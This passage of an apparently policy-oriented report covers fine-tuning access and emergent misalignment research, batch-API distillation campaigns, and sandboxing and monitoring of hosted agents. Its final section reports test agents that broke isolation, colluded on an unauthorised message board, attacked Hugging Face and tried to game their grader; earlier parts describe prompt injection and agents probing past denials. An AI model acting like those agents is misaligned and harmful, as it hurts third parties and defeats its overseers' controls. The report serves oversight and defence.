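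The endpoint was enough to discover the problem and test several explanations, but only OpenAI could explain what happened inside GPT-4o. Some follow-up work also required more access than the endpoint gave. Turner and Soligo's group tested whether a model could learn to give bad medical advice without becoming worse in general. They used open-weight models because the test needed a loss that penalised changes in other subjects. They found that a model could learn to give only bad medical advice, but that this was harder to learn than becoming worse in general.

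Researchers would probably have found emergent misalignment without OpenAI's fine-tuning endpoint, but later. Betley and colleagues also saw it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, but at a rate of only about 5% on the selected questions. It was almost absent in GPT-4o-mini. A team restricted to small or weaker models might have dismissed a few strange answers as noise. A stricter filter that rejected every file of flawed code would have blocked the experiment, along with any attempt to build a model that sabotages its users' software.

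### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI closed its fine-tuning endpoint to new users on 7 May 2026. On 2 July, it also shut out organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Organisations that remain active can create fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027.

OpenAI gave commercial reasons. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is cheaper and faster, and that it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted passages do not mention misuse. The argument is sound for the law firm, because it can now put its style guide and a few sample summaries in the prompt.

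Only training can show what fine-tuning on a customer's data will do to a model that the customer then offers to the public. Putting the same data in a prompt may not have the same effect. When Betley and colleagues put up to 256 of their insecure-code examples in a prompt, GPT-4o did not become broadly misaligned. Afonin and colleagues (2025) later used prompts to produce misbehaviour similar to that caused by training, though with other examples and other models, so the effects of the two methods overlap.

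July's 60-day rule suited businesses better than researchers. A company that depends on a fine-tuned model uses it every day, but a university group may train ten models, publish its results and then not use the models for months. Under the rule, that group lost the right to run a follow-up study.

Fine-tuning is also of limited use in the time that remains. Customers can use their fine-tuned models only until OpenAI retires the base models, and it plans to retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. A customer who starts a job on the last permitted day can use the resulting model for eight days at most, unless OpenAI agrees to sell dedicated capacity for longer. Reinforcement fine-tuning worked only with o4-mini, and OpenAI scheduled that model and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Sawers adds that OpenAI ruled out adding new models to the platform during the wind-down,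 which excludes GPT-6.

### What other providers still offer

Customers can still fine-tune many models elsewhere, but few of them are close to the frontier.

| Provider | Models customers can train | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | In May 2026: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and several open-weight models | GPT-5 only by reinforcement fine-tuning and with approval; older models are retiring |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, generally available since 20 November 2026 | Supervised fine-tuning; launch notes for Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen list no tuning |
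| Amazon | Its Nova models, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.1 and other open-weight models | Methods vary by model |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Open-weight models | No closed models from other companies |

Microsoft is the obvious provider for anyone who wants to repeat the GPT-4o experiments. In February 2026, it said it would be the only provider of GPT-4o fine-tuning from April, and gave newcomers until 31 March to become customers. It plans to retire the deployed models on 31 March 2027, so switching to Microsoft postpones the loss of access by only 11 weeks. Microsoft's schedule listed an earlier retirement date, 14 October 2026, for its GPT-4.1 models.

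Google, by contrast, has widened access to fine-tuning. It offered tuning of Gemini 3.5 Flash only as a preview, then made tuning of 3.8 Flash generally available, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. For Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. Amazon has been adding open-weight models faster. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama, as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Customers can also write their own reward functions as code for a few models on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*.

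This selection is good for studying how training changes language models in general, but poor for answering questions about GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the current Claude models, which regulators and the public most want to know about. A result from an open-weight model is a reason to suspect the same of a closed one, but even two models from the same company can react very differently to the same data, as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did.

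### Open to all, vetted or closed

A provider has three broad policies to choose from.

| Policy | Misuse prevented | Research lost |
|---|---|---|
| Open to all, with checks | Whatever the screening, safety test and filters catch | Experiments that the checks block |
| Vetted accounts | Most anonymous and casual misuse as well, but not misuse by stolen or dishonest accounts | Work by people who lack an institution or whose plans look suspicious |
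| Closed | All misuse of that model by fine-tuning, as long as the weights stay secret | Every outside training experiment on that model |

Closing a fine-tuning endpoint prevents very little misuse if people can download an equally capable model, because someone who wants an assistant without safeguards can fine-tune that model themselves, with nobody screening the data. The closure still stops outside researchers from doing fine-tuning research on a model that many people may be using. The case for restrictions is much stronger when a model is far more capable than any downloadable one, because fine-tuning could then unlock capabilities that people cannot get any other way.

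This favours open access to older models and vetted access to the newest. OpenAI's wind-down does not distinguish between the two. Microsoft's terms for GPT-5 come closer to this arrangement. Microsoft (2026) requires customers to request access, then gives them the support and service commitments that large companies expect, which shows that a provider can sell vetted fine-tuning as an ordinary product. Vetting would not stop one operator from dividing a project among several approved accounts, but it would make each account harder to obtain.

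Vetting also has to allow for research that sounds harmful. A proposal to "train GPT-4o to write insecure code and hide it from the user" sounds like an attack, and a cautious reviewer who had never heard of emergent misalignment would have had good reason to reject it. Reviewers would do better to ask where the trained model will run and who can use it, because a model that only its maker can use is much less dangerous than the same model in a public product.

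The safety test needs a similar exception. Normally nobody can use a model that fails the test, which is right for a product, but a safety researcher may want to study the failure. The provider could let vetted researchers query a failed copy for a month, with full logging and a cap of 1,000 answers. That is enough to ask eight questions 100 times each and measure a 20% rate of misaligned answers to within about three percentage points, but too few to run a product. The filters for weapons and similar subjects should stay on, because a single answer could be enough for somebody looking for a dangerous recipe.

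If a provider considers even this too risky, it can run the jobs itself. Researchers would send their data, controls and test questions, and the provider would train the copies and return the answers. The researchers would have to trust that it had trained the right model on the right data. They could check part of this by including a control with a known result, such as 500 examples that teach the model to end every answer with a particular word. If the answers lacked that word, the researchers would know something had gone wrong, but its presence would not prove that the provider had run the other jobs as requested.

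## Watching batch jobs and use spread over many accounts

With a fine-tuning job, the provider can examine one account, one data file and one finished model. Ordinary requests are harder to judge because someone can split a project into thousands of harmless-looking requests and send them from thousands of accounts. Batch jobs fall between the two in difficulty because one account submits many requests together.

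### How a batch endpoint works

Suppose the law firm wants summaries of several thousand archived contracts by morning:

1. The firm writes a file with one request per line and gives each request a label.
2. It uploads the file, and the provider checks the format and puts the job in a queue.
3. The provider runs the requests in any order.
4. The firm's software asks from time to time whether the job has finished, then downloads the answers and matches them to the contracts by label.

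The main terms come from OpenAI's *Batch API*, Anthropic's *Batch processing*, Google's *Batch API* and Google Cloud's *Batch inference with Gemini*:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per batch | Up to 50,000 | Up to 100,000 | Hundreds of thousands on Google Cloud |
| Time | Within 24 hours | Usually under an hour, 24 hours at most | Usually well under the 24-hour target |
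| Price | Half the normal rate | Half the normal rate | Half the normal rate |

The provider has to store the answers until the customer collects them. OpenAI deletes them after 30 days unless the customer chooses a shorter period, and Anthropic makes them available for 29 days.

Because nobody reads the answers as they arrive, a mistake in the instructions can spoil the whole job. But the delay gives the provider time to compare all the requests in a file and check the answers before releasing any of them. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's guide describes any safety screening specific to batch jobs. OpenAI's guide does describe a validation stage, but it checks only the input file before the job starts.

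Anthropic runs its usual safety classifiers on batch requests. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request comes back marked "succeeded", with the refusal recorded in a separate field. A customer who counts only errors will miss every refusal.

Screening whole files would catch some kinds of misuse much better than others. A reviewer who reads 300 random requests has about a 95% chance of seeing a pattern that makes up 1% of the file, but only a 0.6% chance of finding a single dangerous request among 50,000, so software would still have to check every line. Most of Anthropic's batches finish within an hour, which leaves plenty of time for both checks before the 24-hour limit.

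### Harmless requests that add up

Whole-file screening does nothing about a project that never arrives as one file. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. That averages about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, added four more companies and much larger numbers:

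| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
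| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the February total and DeepSeek for about 1%, although DeepSeek is the best known of the three.

Each account's use could look ordinary. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, reports an earlier count of Alibaba's campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer could easily make in a morning. Use was more conspicuous at the campaign's peak, when about 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That is one exchange every 100 seconds per account, day and night, though a busy company's software might do the same.

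The prompts looked ordinary too. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it.

Other kinds of misuse are also hard to see in a single exchange. In April 2026, Anthropic found a company running more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks, it talked to at least 25,000 users as these characters. The apps charged users for messages and falsely advertised that everyone on the service was human. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, because neither the charges nor the false advertising appeared in it.

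### Signals that link accounts

The provider has to compare customers with one another to find such projects. Anthropic connected DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing. It identified Moonshot partly because details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's traffic matched the company's public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of that traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

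Each signal can have an innocent explanation, and each requires the provider to look at something private:

| Signal | Innocent explanation | What the provider has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payment card | A university pays for its students | Who pays for whom |
| Matching times | A class does the same exercise | When people work and sleep |
| Shared network address | An office or a privacy service | Where people connect from |
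| Repeated prompts | A popular template from a tutorial | What people write |

A provider can therefore act more safely on several signals together than on one. It can also check payment and timing first, and read prompts only when those look suspicious. Users' privacy is still at risk. Anthropic traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and the same methods could identify a journalist testing Claude under a false name.

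Repetition is also the easiest pattern to spot. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, points out that someone could divide a harmful question into different, innocent-looking parts and send each from another account. The provider would then have no repeated prompt to find.

### Resellers and the missing user

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so many people there buy access from resellers known as "transfer stations". The buyer pays in yuan and changes one address in their software to send requests to the reseller. The reseller forwards each request through an account registered abroad and passes the answer back. Anthropic sees the reseller's account and network address, but nothing that reliably identifies the buyer.

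Qian found access at as little as a tenth of the official price. Resellers keep prices low by collecting free sign-up credits, dividing one subscription among several people, or using accounts bought with stolen cards. They can also keep and sell everything buyers send, and some may do so. The customers include students, professors and hobbyists as well as AI companies. The trade is hardly secret. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes a Beijing office building where about six tenants spend their days selling access to American models.

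Resale makes it hard to tell from an account who is using it, since one AI company may be behind 5,000 accounts and many people may share a single account. Anthropic found an account that relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used Claude to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A provider that bans such an account also cuts off its other users and learns little about the person it was worried about.

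Some people whose requests reached Claude didn't know they were using it. Anthropic says Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed them the answers as if its Kimi model had written them. The requests went through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. The requests included internal code and working credentials from Chinese companies, so Anthropic's investigation exposed the private material of people who had never chosen to deal with Anthropic.

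A company can also obtain training data without sending any requests itself. In May, Qian could not confirm that resellers were systematically selling their customers' conversations. In September, Anthropic reported that SenseTime had bought such conversations, and that MiniMax had set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect them. Looking for unnatural prompts will not reveal this, because the prompts in these conversations come from real users who wrote them for their own purposes.

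### Identity checks

Since April 2026, Anthropic has asked some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail the check. Most customers don't have to go through this, but anyone wrongly flagged must give up some privacy or lose their account.

Determined resellers can get around the identity check. Qian describes fake documents, deepfaked faces, and agents who travel to poorer countries to recruit people to pass the check in person. As a precedent, she cites a black market where iris scans made in Cambodia and Kenya for the identity project Worldcoin sold for under $30. At $30 each, verified identities for all 24,000 accounts in the February campaigns would cost $720,000, which a large AI company could afford but a lone fraudster probably could not. The people whose faces the resellers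 use may be harmed more, because criminals can reuse their identities to open bank accounts.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much abuse the checks prevent. The open trade in November suggests that the checks had not shut down the market, but it does not show how large the market would have been without them.

### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how much one account can send in a given time, so it works well against a single heavy user but badly against a network of accounts. If each account can send L requests a day, collecting N exchanges in d days takes N/(L × d) accounts. Collecting 16 million exchanges in 30 days would take about 530 accounts at a limit of 1,000 requests a day, and about 27,000 at a limit of 20. Anthropic has already seen one reseller network run more than 20,000 accounts at once. A limit of 20 would also make Claude useless for an honest programmer whose agent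 sends that many requests in a few minutes.

Batch limits are much higher. OpenAI counts batch requests separately from ordinary ones, so a customer who uses both can send more in total. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would fit into 260 full batches, and OpenAI lets a customer create 2,000 batches an hour, although it caps the amount of text waiting in the queue. A provider could keep these limits for established customers and give new accounts lower ones. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI advised companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* to watch for new accounts that immediately use all they are allowed.

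### Sharing signals between companies

Distillers use several companies' models, so no single provider sees all of their activity. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports one campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini. Zhipu had another American company's model solve cybersecurity problems and Claude grade the answers. It had tried Claude Fable first, but switched to models with weaker safeguards. One company's defences can drive distillers to its competitors, which is a good reason to warn them.

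Anthropic says it identified some of the February campaigns partly because other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. This is better evidence than there is for identity checks, but it shows only that sharing information helps with identification, not that the distillers stopped. The September figures suggest that they continued.

Sharing also makes mistakes more serious, since a wrongly flagged customer could lose access to several companies' models at once. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing payment and network identifiers but not prompts, letting the identifiers expire after a few months, and requiring each company to investigate before it bans anyone.

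The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This would be bad for outside oversight. If a provider mistook a researcher for a distiller, the researcher would unknowingly publish measurements of a model that no ordinary customer uses. An open refusal would also protect the model, and the researcher could appeal it.

### How much the copying helps

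Sceptics think the campaigns matter less than one might expect from the number of exchanges. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. He wrote that this could noticeably improve the later stages of training, but he didn't consider it crucial to the companies' abilities.

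*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, gives a technical reason for doubt. It argues that copied answers mainly help a model get started on a new kind of problem, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. DeepSeek showed with an early reasoning model that reinforcement learning can work without any copied reasoning, though less efficiently. Chinese companies could also pay experts to write examples, as American companies do, but copying is cheaper.

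The US agencies take the opposite view and call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but don't show how much it helped. Anthropic replies with a stronger argument. It says that in its own experiments, fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected were enough to produce significant gains, and that improvements in reasoning carried over to subjects the exchanges barely covered. It also says that Alibaba used Claude to help build reinforcement learning environments, so cutting off access might slow that stage of training too.

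The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. But Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open-weight models can serve as teachers without anyone's API.

Some of Lambert's February argument is out of date. At the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange he assumed, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, roughly ten times his earlier estimate. But many exchanges never become training examples, because the companies also used Claude to grade answers, clean data and write code.

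To settle the matter, someone would have to compare two copies of the same model, one trained with the copied data and one without, and only the accused companies could run that test on their own models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which argues for sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain. Both sides also have interests at stake. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, while Zyphra itself trains on other models' outputs. The evidence supports the claim that copying saves a real amount of time and money, especially in subjects where a company has little data of its own, but not the claim that Chinese progress would stop without Claude.

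### Cheap large samples for researchers

Batch endpoints make rare behaviour affordable for honest researchers to study. Finding an answer that appears once in 10,000 responses takes about 30,000 requests. If each request uses 500 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, including reasoning, the job costs about $660 with Claude Fable 5.2 in a batch, compared with $1,320 at the normal price. With Claude Haiku 5.5, a much cheaper model, it costs about $8. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google suggest using batches for evaluations.

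A batch suits counting better than exploring because the researcher has to write every request in advance. To adjust each question to the last answer, the researcher needs a new batch for every round. Anthropic's batches also can't automatically pass a blocked request to another model. This makes the data cleaner, because every answer comes from the model the researcher chose, but users of a product with that option turned on may see fewer refusals than the researcher does.

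An evaluation can also look a lot like distillation. Thirty thousand near-identical prompts about one narrow skill fit the pattern Anthropic's detectors are designed to detect, and research on how models are built can trigger a classifier meant to stop competitors. OpenAI lets customers attach a description to a batch, but nothing in its guide indicates that anyone reads the description before flagging an account. Providers could let researchers register a large evaluation beforehand, with its size, dates and a contact, and have a person call that contact before suspending the account.

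## Setting up hosted agents and tool-restricted sandboxes

A single request to an agent can lead to dozens of actions, and the person who sent it may not be watching any of them. Anyone setting up an agent has to decide what it can do, who can stop it partway and what record it leaves. Much of this depends on who runs the software that turns the model's output into actions.

### The agent loop

A model only returns text, so other software has to carry out the actions it asks for. When the law firm's agent summarises a contract and emails the summary, that software repeats four steps:

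1. It sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool.
2. The model replies with a tool call, such as a request to open the contract.
3. The software runs the tool, or refuses to.
4. It adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which chooses the next step.

The loop ends when the model's reply contains no tool request. Requests become actions at step 3, so whoever controls that step has the last chance to block an email. The model's only information about what happened is the result it gets back. If the software returns "sent" after the mail server has rejected the message, the agent will tell the user that the summary has arrived.

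### Who runs the loop

Customers of Anthropic's ordinary API run both the agent loop and the tools. With Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the loop, and either Anthropic or the customer can run the tools.

| | Customer runs loop and tools | Provider runs loop, customer runs tools | Provider runs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider sees | Requests, tool descriptions, tool calls and any results the customer sends back | Every model call and tool call, and the results the customer's machine returns | Every model call, tool call and result |
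| What the customer sees | Whatever its own software records | The session history, plus activity on its own machines | The session history that the provider displays |
| What the provider can stop | The model's next reply | The loop | The loop and the tools |
| What the customer can stop | The loop and the tools | Its own tools directly, the loop through the provider's controls | The loop, through the provider's controls |

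If the firm runs everything, the provider can read the email that the model asked to send but can't tell whether the firm's software sent it. The provider also can't verify the tool descriptions. A developer could describe a tool as "save draft" but have it send the email immediately, and the provider's checks would show only a request to save a draft.

If the provider runs the agent loop, the customer depends on what the product displays. Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage* describes a viewer that shows the model's thinking, its tool calls and their results. Only people with a Developer or Admin role can open it, so the firm's compliance officer would need one of those roles or a colleague willing to download the events.

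The arrangement in the middle column can seem more private than it is. When it launched in May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* promised that sensitive files and data would stay within the customer's "enterprise perimeter". But according to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic so that the model can choose its next step. The contract file stays on the firm's server, but when the agent opens it to write a summary, the text goes to Anthropic as a tool result. If the client forbids sharing the contract with outside companies, the firm would still be breaking that rule.

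Customers can also run the whole Managed Agents service on their own infrastructure and store the session data themselves. Under Anthropic's rules, only this form of the service can qualify for zero data retention.

OpenAI has a beta Agents API with similar sessions. It notifies the customer's software when the agent's turn finishes, fails or is cancelled. Developers who want to run more themselves can use OpenAI's Agents SDK, which gained local execution in April 2026. According to VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials*, OpenAI's approach, unlike Anthropic's, did not at that time separate the agent's loop from its tools.

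### Stopping an agent or asking for review

The interface can affect whether a user gets to review an action that a safety check has interrupted. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and can halt activity that looks unauthorised. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), if the classifiers pause a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the user may be able to review the action before it continues. If the model is being used through the API, the task stops instead.

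OpenAI did not explain the difference, but a likely reason is that a person is usually present when ChatGPT is in use, while an API request may come from an unattended program. The program could also approve every flagged action automatically, which would make the review worthless. Stopping is safer in that case, but it gives an honest API customer no chance to explain that the action was allowed.

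It can also leave work half done. If the firm's agent stops after emailing 40 of 100 summaries, restarting the job from the beginning would send 40 people a second copy, so the firm's software needs its own list of finished steps. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI warned that the checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

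OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that this monitoring covers all tool use by Astra outside the company. It therefore applies even when the customer runs the loop, because OpenAI's model still chooses each step. OpenAI can withhold the next step, but it can't recall an email or shut down a program already running on the customer's server. Automatic monitors can also miss things, as OpenAI's tests of Astra showed.

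According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, a customer using its hosted agents can let a tool run automatically, require approval for every call, or have Anthropic's server evaluate each call. Under the third option, the server allows the call, denies it or asks the customer for approval. The customer can't override a denial, but the agent receives an error message and keeps working.

This saves more of the work than stopping the task, but it also lets the agent look for another way to do what the server blocked. OpenAI's API rule doesn't allow that. For a job like summarising contracts, carrying on is probably better, but an agent with access to a payment system should stop until someone has looked at what it was trying to do.

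The server also considers the user's requests when deciding whether to allow a call, which helps it recognise authorised work. Everything the customer's software submits as a user message counts towards this decision. If the firm puts the agent on its public website and passes on visitors' messages, a stranger's request could lead the server to allow a call it would otherwise have denied. Anthropic advises customers to require approval for any tool that visitors shouldn't be able to run without review.

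A session that requests approval waits indefinitely, so an agent that needs permission at 2 a.m. may do nothing until the office opens. Anthropic's *Session event stream* also lets customers interrupt or redirect an agent while it runs, without waiting for it to request approval.

### The parts of a sandbox

Most parts of a sandbox limit what the agent can do. The session log only records it, and approval steps do both.

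| Part | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Listed tools | Use of any other tool | Harmful use of a listed tool |
| File scope | Access to files outside the scope | Damage to files inside it |
| Network rules | Connections to other addresses | Sending data to an allowed address |
| Separate credentials | Copying a password or key | Misusing the account that the key opens |
| Approval steps | Any action until someone agrees | Whatever a hurried person approves |
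| Time and spending limits | Further steps after the limit | Harm done before it |
| Session log | Nothing | Everything, but with a record |

Removing a tool doesn't stop an agent from doing something that another of its tools also allows. Anthropic's standard set includes a shell, which runs any command the agent types. If the firm removes the email tool but leaves the shell and an open internet connection, the agent can still send the contract elsewhere. The standard tools run without approval by default. Tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services, need approval by default, so a tool that someone later adds to a connected service can't run unnoticed.

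Neither default covers custom tools, which run in the customer's own application. If the firm wrote its own email tool, it also has to write the approval step. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a useful rule for conflicting permissions. It checks bans first, then rules that require approval, then permissions, so a broad permission can't cancel a specific ban.

Agents can affect one another's work if they share files. Anthropic gives every session a new sandbox with its own files. According to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*, Google's agents can share a sandbox if the customer gives them the same environment ID. The sandbox lasts until seven days after the last interaction. Sharing helps agents work as a team, but one agent can leave a file that changes what another does on a later day. Someone investigating the second agent would also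 have to read the first one's history.

Network rules can allow more access than they appear to. Google's sandbox has no internet access until the customer lists the permitted addresses. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes a "limited" mode that likewise blocks everything the customer hasn't allowed. But one setting for installing software allows access to 36 more addresses, including GitHub and other sites where anyone can publish code, and Anthropic can change that list. Reviewers of a "limited" environment should therefore ask for the full list of permitted addresses.

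Web search needs separate attention because it runs on Anthropic's servers. In an Anthropic-hosted sandbox with limited networking, the list of allowed addresses also applies to searches. If the firm hosts the sandbox itself, its firewall doesn't affect searches, so the firm has to restrict the search tool as well. Anthropic also tells customers that "model behavior is not a security control" and warns that an agent may try another approach after a website blocks it.

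Credentials are safest outside the sandbox. Managed Agents keeps them in a separate vault and uses them on the agent's behalf when a tool needs them. A malicious web page therefore can't trick the agent into revealing them, because the agent never has them. The page could still trick the agent into emailing the wrong person, because the email tool works even though the agent can't read the password. Customers who run the tools themselves have to arrange some of this separation, and Anthropic tells them to keep their Claude API key off the machine where the agent's commands run.

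Spending limits work well for stopping an agent that is stuck in a loop. According to Anthropic's *Session budgets*, a session that reaches its dollar limit finishes the current model request, then pauses until someone raises or removes the limit. Such limits offer little protection against harmful actions, which are often cheap. If each step costs two cents, a $5 limit allows 250 steps, each of which could send an email.

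For each call to a standard or MCP tool, the session log shows whether Anthropic's server allowed it, denied it or asked for approval. But Anthropic doesn't keep old versions of the sandbox's settings. If a customer changes its network rules in March, someone reviewing a session from February may see that the agent contacted a website but not whether the rules allowed it at the time. Anthropic advises customers who often change these settings to keep their own record.

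### What developers disclose about their agents

Customers can look up these details if a product is well documented, but many agents have little documentation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, such as its safeguards, test results and known incidents, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 possible entries (56%).

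| What the developer had made public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed records of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Use of a sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own safety reports. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories. The agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in just one.

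Business agents had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat products. These gaps matter because companies connect the agents to customer records and often let an event, such as a new email, start them without anyone present. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents, including IBM's watsonx and HubSpot's Breeze, although all four can work unsupervised. On some business platforms, customers can't stop one agent without stopping all of them.

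The Index relies on public documents, so an empty entry doesn't prove that a company has no safeguard or has run no tests. The team gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantial comments. Private tests may well make an agent safer, but outside overseers can't check them or use them to choose between products.

A safety report on the underlying model fills only part of the gap. HubSpot builds Breeze on OpenAI's models, and each customer then chooses its own instructions and triggers. OpenAI can test the model, but not every agent built on it. HubSpot can't foresee how each customer will use Breeze, and the customer can't inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may give regulators and buyers false assurance.

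### Why a sandbox test may not carry over

The same problem arises when a company tests its own agent. Suppose the law firm tests an agent that can only read contracts and save summaries. The worst it can do is write a bad summary or damage a file. The agent does well, so the firm gives it web search and email. A web page can now contain instructions meant for the agent, and the agent can send a contract to whoever wrote them. Neither danger existed in the test, so the good result doesn't show whether the agent can handle them.

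The number of possible call sequences also grows quickly with the number of tools. An agent that makes five calls in a row has 3^5 = 243 possible sequences with three tools and 10^5 = 100,000 with ten, before counting differences in what it writes in each call. A tester could try every sequence with three tools but only a sample with ten.

Tests and deployments often differ in other ways. For example, a person may approve every action during testing but let the agent run freely afterwards. Test results can therefore make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it will be in use.

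OpenAI tested agents on very hard or impossible hacking tasks where they could instead try to break into the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that these figures don't describe normal use. Sol's figure may overstate the danger to customers, whose requests go through safeguards. Astra's result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of task and one set of tools.

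OpenAI also compared the models on more than 54,000 simulated internal programming tasks. It reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. These tasks are closer to ordinary work, so the result is more useful to a customer who wants a programming agent. It is still of little help in predicting how an agent would behave when handling a law firm's email.

A better test uses the exact tools, permissions and network rules planned for deployment, but with harmless copies of anything dangerous. For example, the firm could give the agent an email tool that looks normal but saves each message instead of sending it. The firm should repeat the test whenever it adds a tool or relaxes an approval rule. The agent might still recognise a copy as fake, and a test of one agent won't show what many agents could do together.

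### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, and OpenAI intended to keep them fully isolated from one another. It had turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking because the test measures that skill.

About 1,200 of the agents communicated anyway, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Between 8 and 13 July, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and gained access to private databases and code. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

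The failed isolation also undermined the test, because OpenAI had set out to measure separate agents. The agents pooled their discoveries and assigned one another work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR concluded that together they achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone.

#### What the records showed

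METR examined a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw reasoning. The reasoning suggested that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The actions alone might have suggested that they did it to steal answers.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve as intended. Many of the agents had such tasks and were looking for another way to pass. They had worked out early on how to produce the correct answers, but expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI had no such grader, so they could have passed by submitting those answers. The reasoning also showed that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

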